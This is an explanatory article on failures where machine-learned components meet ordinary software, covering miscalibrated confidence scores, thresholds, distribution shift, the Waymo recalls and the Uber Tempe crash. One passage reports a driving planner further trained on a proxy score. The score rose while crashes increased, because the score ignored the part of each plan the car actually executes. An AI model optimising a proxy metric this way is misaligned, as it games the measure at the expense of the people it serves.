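# Hazards where machine-learned components meet conventional software

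## What passes between a learned module and ordinary code

Many software systems combine learned modules with conventional code. A *learned module* is a component whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, a program that forecasts house prices, or a language model. *Conventional code* is software written as explicit rules, which does the same thing every time for the same input and state. An *interface* is the point where data passes between the two, in either direction. Developers normally test the two sides separately, using data held out from training for the learned module and software tests for the code. Both sides can pass their tests and the combined system can still fail, for example by braking when nothing is in the way, not braking when it should, or overpaying for a house.

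### From camera to brake

Automated driving is a convenient example because its interfaces are easy to list. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual chain: sensors collect data, a perception module extracts the objects and road markings, a planning module chooses a trajectory, and a control module sends commands to the steering and brakes.

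A simplified self-driving car might have one camera that takes ten pictures a second. A *detector* (a neural network) marks the objects in each picture. A *tracker* (ordinary code) links the marks from successive pictures into one object with a position, a speed and a history. A *planner*, here also ordinary code, uses the tracker's list of objects to choose the car's path and speed, and a brake controller applies the deceleration the planner sets. For one picture, the detector might return the label "pedestrian", a score of 0.62, a position 31 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left, give or take a metre, and the time the picture was taken, 14:03:07.2. The tracker's programmer had to assume something about each of these items.

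| What crosses | What the receiving code does with it | What the programmer takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Label ("pedestrian") | Chooses how the object is likely to move | The same object keeps the same label |
| Confidence score (0.62) | Drops the object if the score is below a threshold, say 0.5 | A given score always means the same chance of being right |
| Position (31 m, 2 m) | Matches the object to one from the last picture | Metres, measured from a fixed point on the car |
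| Error estimate (1 m) | Decides how far to trust the new position over the old track | Real errors are about that large |
| Timestamp | Divides distance moved by time passed to get a speed | The time is when the camera took the picture, not when the detector finished |

A small timestamp error can cause a large error in estimated speed. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between pictures taken 0.1 seconds apart. If the software stamps those pictures 0.05 seconds apart, the tracker computes a speed of 2.8 metres per second, and the planner responds as if the pedestrian were running.

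Each stage passes on less information than it receives. In this car the tracker reports only whether there is an object, so the planner can't distinguish a score of 0.51 from one of 0.99, and the planner sends the brake a single number. Ordinary code also passes data to the detector, cropping and rescaling each picture first.

### Average performance and guarantees

A *contract* sets out what a component may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. Programmers write some contracts down and leave others implicit. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses tax software to show the benefit of a strict contract. One component computes income, another computes deductions, and a third prints the return. Each output is right or wrong, so if the return is wrong, a programmer can check each component in turn to find the faulty one. Fixing one component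 never makes the whole less correct; at worst, it exposes an existing bug in another.

Nobody can write a contract like that for "find the pedestrians". Developers use machine learning there precisely because they can't state the rule. (Kästner and his co-authors concede that ordinary software often has weak contracts as well. Two blog plug-ins, one replacing "[:weather:]" with a forecast and one replacing ":]" with a smiley, each work alone and mangle each other's text together. The difference is one of degree.)

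A model's developers can offer good average performance on data like the training data. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The same study finds that current components discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. It says they should at least report calibrated uncertainty, so that claims made with 99% confidence are correct 99% of the time.

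The code downstream needs a usable answer on every call. At ten pictures a second, a detector that is right on 99% of pictures makes one error every ten seconds on average. The errors won't be evenly spaced, because a pedestrian who is hard to make out in one picture is usually hard to make out in the next.

Even the average holds only while the data a model receives resembles the data it was trained on. A difference between the two is called *distribution shift*. The National Academies give three causes: gaps in the training data, training on simulations, and a change in the mix of cases, for example when a hospital with very different patients adopts a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital.

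The surrounding system can cause a shift by itself. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran publicly released driving detectors on their own vehicles. One detector had been trained on two pictures a second from cameras about 1.5 metres above the road. On a car whose five cameras sat some 20 centimetres higher, had a different field of view and took ten pictures a second, its accuracy at finding vehicles (mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1) was 0.041, even with the correct camera calibration. Adjusting the pictures, the built-in camera height and the update interval raised that to 0.420 without changing any weights. The detector in effect required a particular camera height and picture interval, but programmers could not read these requirements because they were encoded in its weights.

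### Failures that need both sides

An *interface failure* occurs when each component passes its own tests but the combined system does something wrong. This excludes ordinary model errors, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in clear daylight, because the detector's output is wrong whatever code receives it. It also excludes ordinary software bugs, such as a brake controller crashing on 29 February, which even a perfect detector would not prevent.

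Another detector that Zhu and colleagues tested does show this hazard. It updates an object's speed with the rule v ← v + δ/Δ, where δ is how far the object seems to have moved and Δ is the time between updates. In training, Δ was half a second. At ten updates a second, the same error in position produces five times the error in speed, and the detector gave parked vehicles a median speed of 0.41 metres per second. Going back to half-second updates removed the phantom motion. Timestamping images taken half a second apart as if they were 0.1 seconds apart brought it back, at 1.90 metres per second. The fault came from combining tolerable position errors, a correct division and a faster camera, which is normally an improvement.

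Real incidents rarely fit a single category. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collected 150 incident reports from systems that join several AI components. In one, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new embedding model (a model that turns text into numbers for comparison), while users' queries still went through the old one. Average similarity between queries and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search component still returned its usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. The failure was partly a configuration bug and partly a distribution shift.

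Across the collection, operators took an average of 4.2 days to notice failures in which the system kept running and passed its health checks, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The evidence is weak, because a small number of organisations supplied 53 of the reports and one prominent example cannot have happened as described. Rounding supposedly changed a threshold of 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 and broke an equality check, but those are the same number in the 64-bit format that Python and TypeScript use. Still, the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the averages were considerably wrong.

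### How much code surrounds a model

The best-known study of the inside of a large system covers a version that is now out of date. In *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) examined version 5.0 of Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. They found 28 models in about 621,000 lines of code, and a good deal of that code corrects the models' output. One routine deletes detected traffic lights whose bounding boxes have negative area, which no real object can have. Another rule changes a traffic light's colour to "unknown" if no colour scores above 0.5. The traffic-light tracker overrules the detector when it reports green right after yellow, because a yellow light does not turn directly to green.

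Apollo's thresholds also differ by module: 0.95 for one lane detector, 0.4 for obstacles in camera images, and 0.1 for obstacles in laser scans. Each threshold is specific to a particular model. If a retrained detector gives slightly lower scores and the 0.4 threshold stays the same, the code will delete objects it used to keep. Peng and colleagues warn that code which fails to change along with its model can introduce bugs, and they found little protection against this in Apollo, whose automated tests ran 21.5% of its lines and 13.3% of its branches. Yet during a ten-second recorded drive, the perception and prediction methods that were used ran an average of 1,965 times each.

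Elsewhere, the safeguards are often missing. Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, analysed 2,928 open-source projects. On average, 34% of a project's functions involved machine learning (a lower bound, since their method misses some wrappers). The average was 24% in a sample of projects that apply machine learning to a practical problem. Only a third of all the projects had any unit test. The team then read 26 end-user applications closely and found code that processes model outputs in eight, found none in nine, and could not tell in the other nine. Most of that code converted formats, such as turning tokens back into text, though one Go-playing program checked that the model's moves were valid. Many open-source projects are prototypes, so these findings are weak evidence about a production braking system.

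Good test coverage of the code can hide the same gap. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems*, studied Rasa, a widely used toolkit for building chatbots. Rasa's tests ran 93.2% of its statements, a far higher share than Apollo's tests did, but exercised only 30 of the 199 ways the team listed in which its components can work together. They exercised none of the fifty that were confidence checks, in which one component inspects another's output and triggers a fallback if, for instance, the top score is too low or too close to the runner-up. The list includes every pairing that the documentation permits, some of which perhaps nobody uses, so 30 out of 199 may look worse than it is. The lack of tests for confidence checks is harder to explain this way, because the fifty pairings reduce to two basic patterns and the tests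 missed both.

### When a better part makes a worse whole

Fixing one module in a chain of learned modules can make the whole system less correct, which never happens in the tax program. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) is the standard demonstration. It studied a system that writes captions for pictures. A detector lists words for what it finds, with scores. A language model composes 500 likely captions from those words without access to the picture, and a ranker picks the best one. For a picture of a teddy bear in glasses with a keyboard, the detector wrongly listed "computer", and the caption put the bear on top of a computer. When the researchers corrected the list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, though there was no person in the picture. The language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely,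 so it added a person wearing them.

That example is a single picture. Across 1,000 pictures, correcting the detector's lists by hand raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 68.0%, so improving the detector's output usually did help. The only correction that lowered the share was correcting the activity words alone, which reduced it to 57.1%. That is a drop of seven captions in a thousand, which is weak evidence of harm.

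Newer measurements show the same mixture in driving. Zhu and colleagues tested two planners in simulation, the rule-based PDM-Closed and the learned Diffusion Planner. They gave the planners objects from several detectors, and then the true objects. The figures are the percentage of test events each planner completed successfully.

| Objects given to the planner | Detector accuracy | PDM-Closed | Diffusion Planner |
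|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, as released | 0.029 | 71.4 | 48.0 |
| Detector A, adapted to the car | 0.450 | 79.9 | 60.7 |
| Detector B, as released | 0.204 | 76.3 | 59.4 |
| Detector B, adapted to the car | 0.405 | 82.4 | 58.9 |
| True objects | – | 89.7 | 56.8 |

The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, did better with every improvement in detection. The learned planner, Diffusion Planner, did much better once detector A was no longer missing almost everything, but it gained nothing when detector B's accuracy doubled, and it did worse with ground truth than with three of the four detectors. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, and the numbers alone don't show the cause. Still, anyone who had tested detector B only with PDM-Closed would have wrongly expected its improvement to help Diffusion Planner too.

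Systems that search for documents and then write an answer have a version of this problem. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) confirms earlier findings that irrelevant passages from a stronger search component mislead the language model more than those from a weak one, because they look more relevant. A stronger search component should also return more of the right passages, so the net effect can still be good. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) assumes, for the sake of analysis, that improving any module improves the whole system. That is a fair first guess based on the captioning averages, but it fails for detector B with Diffusion Planner.

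Part of the problem is how people score each component. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that standard detection scores weigh all errors equally, regardless of how the planner would have to respond. Planner scores have had the same problem. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the system with the lowest trajectory error among comparable methods had the second-worst driving score. A newer planning score matched simulator driving scores far more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.

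Zhu and colleagues then gave a planner further training on a close relative of that newer score, which raised its score from 0.698 to 0.809. In simulated driving, however, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1%, and the share of events with an at-fault collision rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The test had only 90 events, half of them chosen because the original planner did badly on them, and the same recipe improved driving on a public data set. The team traced the worse driving to the start of each plan. The planner produces a plan several seconds long, but the car executes only about the first half second before asking for a new one. The score covers the whole plan, and making the opening segment 1 metre per second too fast changed it by less than 0.001. After the extra training, the opening segment ran 0.70 metres per second above the car's current speed, up from 0.18, and each new plan added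 the excess again. When the team instead rewarded the planner mainly for what the car would execute, success rose to 95.2%.

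## Confidence scores used as if they were probabilities

In the simplified car, the detector gave a pedestrian a score of 0.62, and the tracker dropped any object that scored below 0.5. A programmer who writes such a rule usually reads 0.62 as a 62% chance that the pedestrian is real. That is sometimes about right, but the formula behind the score doesn't guarantee it, and a wrong score can change what the code does without changing the model's accuracy.

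### How a network produces a score

The last layer of a classifying network produces one raw number per class, called a *logit*, which can be of any size and either sign. A function called *softmax* turns the logits z₁ to z_K into scores:

score of class i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the logits are 4.0 for "pedestrian", 1.5 for "cyclist" and 0.5 for "signpost". Their exponentials are 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, which add up to 60.7, so the scores are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. These are positive and add up to 1, as probabilities must, but any other three logits would also give scores that do. Doubling all three logits raises the pedestrian's score to 0.99, and halving them lowers it to 0.68. The label is "pedestrian" every time. The formula has no term for how often the network is right. (Many detectors score each class separately with a close relative of softmax, the sigmoid. The same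 argument applies.)

Training ties the scores only loosely to frequencies. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the score on the correct label, and its average is lowest when scores equal true frequencies. But a large network can learn to label nearly all its training examples correctly. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that training can then still reduce the loss by pushing the scores closer to 1. On new data the network makes more mistakes, but its scores stay high.

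### Calibration and its measures

A model is *calibrated* if, among all outputs with score p, a fraction p are right:

P(label is right | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Nobody can check this for every value of p with finite data, so researchers sort outputs into groups by score. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between mean score and share right, weighted by group size:

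ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here n is the number of outputs, B_m is the m-th group, acc is the share of the group that is right, and conf is its mean score. An invented example with 100 outputs:

| Scores | Outputs | Mean score | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
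| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| All | 100 | 0.81 | 0.68 | | ECE = 0.130 |

This model is overconfident in every group. The ECE alone wouldn't show that, because it drops the sign of each gap.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks", by Guo et al., made calibration a standard concern in deep learning. On a set of small images in 100 classes, LeNet, an old five-layer network, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a far more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. The paper's remedy is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by a single number T, chosen on held-out data, before the softmax. This cut the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.26%. Dividing by T never changes which class ranks first, so accuracy stays the same and an accuracy test won't reveal the change. But the change can affect code that uses a threshold. A T of 2 would lower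 the pedestrian's score from 0.90 to 0.68, which no longer passes a threshold of 0.8.

Calibration fitted on a held-out set holds only for data like that set. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors moved to new settings, finds that calibration often fails there and is hard to repair without labelled data from the new setting.

### What a detector's score refers to

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime driving pictures only, then tested them in bad weather and at night. Three of the five, one from each family of designs:

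| Detector | ECE, clear | ECE, rain | ECE, night | Accuracy lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.284 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.548 | 0.579 | 63% |

DETR was by far the least accurate of the five even in clear weather, so its figures may reflect a poor training run more than the design. The YOLO row, where accuracy halved and calibration held, may make calibration look better than it is. A detector can report any number of boxes, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that many of them have scores near zero. If 900 boxes with a mean score of 0.02 are added to the 100 outputs in the worked example, and 2% of them are right, their mean score matches their accuracy. The ECE then falls from 0.130 to 0.013, yet every score that would pass a threshold of 0.5 is as wrong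 as before.

Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues (2021), in *From Black-box to White-box*, discarded boxes below 0.3 for this reason. They also showed that ordinary code can make well-calibrated scores overconfident. Detectors typically draw many overlapping boxes around one object, and non-maximum suppression keeps the best and deletes the rest. For people in everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN's scores were reasonably well calibrated before this step and highly overconfident after it. For example, a detector might draw nine boxes around one pedestrian and a tenth around a signpost, all with a score of 0.9, so that nine in ten are right. Suppression keeps one box for each object, and now only one in two is right, but both still have a score of 0.9. Calibrating the scores before suppression didn't help, because suppression undid the calibration.

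Calibration error also depends on what counts as a correct detection. Researchers normally count a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one by some minimum share. For another detector, RetinaNet, Schwaiger and colleagues measured a calibration error of 16.2% when they required an overlap of 0.5 and 31.7% when they required 0.75. A planner that must locate a pedestrian's edge to within a few centimetres needs a different probability from the one the tester checked.

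The most important input to a planner is whether the road ahead is free, and a detector gives no score for that. An object it misses has no box and so no score. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that nobody can recalibrate a probability the detector never outputs. The paper derives such a probability from the detector's scores, and in its experiments a correction reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.0023 for regions of one fixed size. For regions of other sizes, calibration was about as bad with the correction as without it.

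Where scores do exist, simple corrections still work well. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Kuzucu et al., 2026) reports that isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to observed frequencies, beat a detector built for calibration by more than 7 points of calibration error. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (Küppers, 2023) reports that calibrating a detector's outputs significantly improved downstream tracking.

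### Language models

Code can get a confidence score from a language model either by reading the softmax score of a *token* (a word or piece of a word) or by asking the model to write a number. The softmax score is only for the next piece of text. Since a correct answer can begin in several ways, a low token score does not necessarily mean the answer is doubtful.

Several companies now sell "decision models", which choose among fixed verdicts and return a score for each, for other software to act on. The providers describe these scores as probabilities or as calibrated. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 9,852 texts, asking whether each text contained a particular kind of error. Four were mildly overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.083 and 0.136. The fifth, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, had an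 ECE of 0.187. When it judged whether a text contradicted its source, it was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95. The general-purpose model gpt-6-sol, which wrote down its own estimates, gave 0.9 or more to 88% of its decisions, including 69% of its errors, so a rule that sends only decisions below 0.9 to a person would miss most of its errors.

The data set accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence among the decision models, while the choice of model accounted for only 15%. So a team that calibrates a threshold on one task learns little about the next.

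The gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy can vary greatly between tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 that were well posed and still open, its average stated chance was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 0.103. Selecting problems by their estimates can favour overestimates, but calibrated estimates would still have matched the success rate, and a confidence threshold selects outputs in the same way. On a much easier task, telling AI-generated portraits from real ones, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the average confidence of the related gpt-5.6-sol was within 0.1 percentage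 points of its accuracy. Other models in that test were up to 29 points overconfident. The pattern fits *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which found overconfidence on average, more of it on hard tasks, and underconfidence on the easiest.

Better models don't reliably give better confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models. Each model's *Brier score* was the average squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25%. The worst, at 0.367, was one of Google's newest at the time. *ConfidenceBench* also stresses that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is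 a tie at 0.103.

Miscalibrated scores can still be useful for ranking. In the conjecture study, the model solved 2 of the 42 problems it rated between 0.50 and 0.59, and 3 of the 8 it rated between 0.80 and 0.89. A mathematician would do well to try the higher-rated problems first. Code that compares the scores with a fixed threshold also needs them to be calibrated.

### Where the threshold should be

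How much more depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the true probability that a pedestrian is there, C_false the cost of braking for nothing, and C_miss the cost of not braking for a real pedestrian. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not braking has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss, that is, when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

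A threshold of 0.5 is correct only if both mistakes are equally harmful. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. Apollo's threshold of 0.1 for obstacles in laser scans is consistent with that ratio, though Baidu's engineers may not have derived it that way.

Now suppose the detector gives a score of 0.08, but objects with this score are pedestrians 20% of the time. The code does nothing because 0.08 is below 0.1. Over 100 such cases, it misses 20 pedestrians at a cost of 9 each, for a total of 180. Braking every time would have caused 80 false alarms at a cost of 1 each, for a total of 80. If the score had been accurate, doing nothing would have been the right choice, since 8 misses would cost 72 and 92 false alarms would cost 92. The total cost is therefore more than twice what it should be, even though the programmer derived the right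 threshold and wrote the comparison correctly.

The score here is too low because the detector is overconfident about the more common class, "no pedestrian", which is the same kind of error that nearly all the measurements show. With two classes, a score of 0.08 for "pedestrian" is a score of 0.92 for "no pedestrian", and the detector is right about "no pedestrian" only 80% of the time.

*A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026) measured the cost of decisions based on confidence scores in a system that sorts failed software tests, some of which fail only by chance. The system used one threshold throughout, set from a cost model. With uncalibrated scores, decisions cost 765.4 units on later data from the same source and 1,224.5 on a different workload, although the expected calibration error (ECE) was nearly the same (0.337 and 0.336).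 Part of the increase may come from the mix of cases in the second test. Calibrated scores usually lowered the cost, even when the cost model was wrong by a factor of two.

### The Waymo utility pole

The formula needs costs as well as probabilities, and a vehicle's software may have to estimate those too. This may have played a part in a crash in Phoenix, Arizona, on 21 May 2024. A Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alleyway when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car and injured nobody. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that its cars could hit a pole or similar permanent object if four things were true at once:

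1. The object stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception system gave the object a "low damage score".
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

The recall covered 672 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. The company updated the vehicles' software between 29 May and 3 June, and by 6 June every vehicle also had a new map with hard road edges near poles. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 5 June to report the defect.

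Waymo did not disclose how the software computed the damage score, whether a network learned it or a programmer wrote it as a rule, or what the planner did with it. The company entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause. The name suggests that the score estimated how much harm a collision would do. The planner may have used it as C_miss, though this is a guess. If so, a low score would have raised the threshold for avoiding the pole. Cutting C_miss from 9 to 0.25, for example, raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8, and the car would then ignore a pole with a perfectly calibrated detection score of 0.75. The four conditions do establish that the software could perceive the pole, score it and still drive into it, and that a line on the map or another object close by would have kept the car away.

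Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers a second recall a year later, of 1,212 vehicles with the same generation of software, after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, again without injuries. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 13 May 2024, eight days before the pole crash, and cited seven such collisions. Waymo later told the agency of nine more. The company attributes them to how the software detected the object "or" how it responded to the detection, a description broad enough to include nearly everything a self-driving car does. It mentions no damage score and again reports no cause. The last of these collisions happened on 11 December 2024, six months after every car had the remedy for poles, so that remedy did not fix the problem with barriers. The two problems may share a cause, but Waymo has published nothing that shows this.

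### When the mix of cases changes

A score can be perfectly calibrated and become wrong without any change to the model. Suppose a team tests a detector on data in which half the cases are pedestrians, and finds that outputs with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1. On the road, only 1% of the cases are pedestrians. If pedestrians and non-pedestrians each look the same as before, and only their proportions have changed, the odds change by the ratio of the old and new base rates:

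new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds) = 9 × (1/99) / (1/1) = 1/11

Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of 1/12, or about 0.08. Counting cases gives the same answer. If 9% of pedestrians and 1% of other things get this score, then it is given to 450 pedestrians and 50 others among 10,000 test cases, but to 9 pedestrians and 99 others among 10,000 cases on the road. The code still receives 0.9, far above its threshold of 0.1, although the true probability is now slightly below that threshold.

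Programmers can apply this correction in one line of code if they know both base rates. They often don't know the second, and the correction fails if the objects also look different now.

Searching for faces in a large database is an extreme case, since almost every comparison is between two different people. In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. Suppe (2018) reported in *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test* that the group compared photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, leaving the threshold at its default of 80%. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members to mugshots.

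Amazon blamed the threshold, and a spokesperson told BuzzFeed that 80% was acceptable for photos of hot dogs, chairs and animals but that the company advised police to use at least 95%. Soon afterwards Matt Wood, who ran machine learning at Amazon's cloud division, recommended 99%, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*. The ACLU replied that Amazon's website showed 80% for verifying users by their faces. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* adds that a 2017 blog post by Amazon and an Oregon sheriff's office had used 85% for searching arrest photos.

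Amazon's statement, printed in Inverse, called the threshold "the percentage likelihood that Rekognition found a match", while The Washington Times (2018) called it a "similarity" score between two photos. These are different quantities. A similarity score depends only on the two photos, but the likelihood of a match also depends on how many of the people in the search are really in the database. If no member of Congress was among the mugshots, every match had to be wrong, whatever its score. Checking 535 members against 25,000 mugshots took over 13 million comparisons, so 28 false matches is roughly two in a million. Rekognition could be very good at telling faces apart and still produce that many false matches.

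Amazon was right that the threshold should depend on the use. But the ACLU has the stronger argument, because Amazon shipped a single default for every use and its published examples for faces used thresholds well below 95%.

### A better model behind an old threshold

Replacing a model can invalidate a threshold even when accuracy rises. Suppose some code accepts any label with a score of at least 0.9 and sends the rest to a person. Out of 1,000 pictures, the old model labels 700 correctly. It gives 400 of its labels a score of 0.9 or more, and 92% of those are right, so the code accepts 32 wrong labels. The new model labels 800 pictures correctly. But it also gives twice as many labels a score of 0.9 or more, and only 85% of those 800 high-scoring labels are right. The code now accepts 120 wrong labels, nearly four times as many as before.

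It is hard to predict from a model's headline results whether its confidence scores can be used as probabilities. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models for deciding when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% differed more than threefold between models. One model's F1 score (a measure out of 100 that combines misses and false alarms) fell 28 points when it ran at another model's threshold. The model that ranked cases best was also the worst calibrated.

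A new version of the same model can have a similar effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) looked at language models that grade other models' answers. Repeated runs of one version already disagree on some verdicts. Moving to a new version raised the share of changed verdicts by 12, 35 and 14 percentage points in the three model families tested. In one family, 93% of the scores were the same value, so a threshold could separate very few of them.

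OpenAI offers a free moderation service that scores text and images for categories such as violence. It warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model, so rules based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". The upgrades happen behind a model name that ends in "latest", so a developer's program can behave differently even though its code hasn't changed. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes earlier OpenAI documentation that told developers not to interpret the scores as probabilities. But Mozilla.ai, which publishes software that wraps the same service, promises "a calibrated per-category probability score" on its page *OpenAI Moderation*. A programmer who read only Mozilla.ai's page could reasonably put the score straight into the cost formula.

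One solution is to keep the score's meaning fixed by recalibrating it at every release. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco for models that detect attacks. It converts each new model's raw scores so that a threshold of 0.5 always flags 0.1% of harmless inputs, and a threshold of 0.7 always flags 0.01%. This *false-positive rate* depends only on harmless inputs, so it stays the same when attacks become more or less common. On credit card data, the actual rate was within 2.3% of the target (in relative terms) for targets from 10% down to 0.1%. The test used one model and one data set, so it didn't include an actual update. The method also needs about 64,000 harmless examples to estimate a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value. Converting the false-positive rate into the p in the cost formula still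 requires knowing how common attacks are and how many of them the model catches.

Liu and colleagues chained several decision models together without setting a threshold on their scores. Each model passed a fixed share of its cases, those it was least confident about, to the next model, because a common threshold would have passed on very different shares from different models. With the best shares, the chain beat its strongest single member by 1.9 to 3.3 points of accuracy (averaged over the two classes) on three of the five kinds of error. It gained 0.7 points on the fourth and nothing on the fifth. This kind of rule still works if the scale of the scores changes, but it passes on the same share even on a day when every case is hard.

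## Changing object labels and the code that tracks and predicts

A detector scores an object for every class it can recognize, but it usually passes only the highest-scoring class to the code that tracks the object and predicts its motion. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe this as the typical interface between perception and forecasting in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*. The label then determines how the code expects the object to move. The code can use it to choose a *motion model* (equations for how such an object moves, since a pedestrian can step sideways and a car can't) and a *goal* (a presumed intention, such as "continue along this lane").

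The tracking and prediction code receives only the top class, so a tiny change in the scores can cause a large change in the prediction. Suppose an object in the road scores 0.41 as a bicycle and 0.40 as a pedestrian, and the two scores swap in the next image. The code expects a bicycle to ride along the lane at 5 metres per second and be 15 metres further up the road in three seconds, but expects a pedestrian to cross at 1.4 metres per second and be 4.2 metres to the side. A change of 0.01 in each score has moved the predicted position by almost 16 metres. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the two classes may really be about equally likely.

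Labels change fairly often. In recordings that Lyft released from its self-driving cars, Ivanovic and colleagues found that 2.1% of objects changed label while the cars were observing them. Most of these changes were between "unknown" and a known class, but about 14,500 objects switched from one known class to another. Even nearby objects switched. The software labelled one pedestrian, who was waiting to cross right beside the self-driving car, as a car.

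### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the official findings.

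Uber's software labelled each object "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "other", and predicted its path with these rules:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally got the goal of travelling along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions.
- When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.
- An "other" object got no goal. The software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path.
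- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal either. The software could predict a crossing from the person's observed speed, but only while the label stayed "pedestrian".

The software never gave the woman that label. This is what it did instead:

| Seconds before impact | SUV speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, a laser range sensor) | Static |
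| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |
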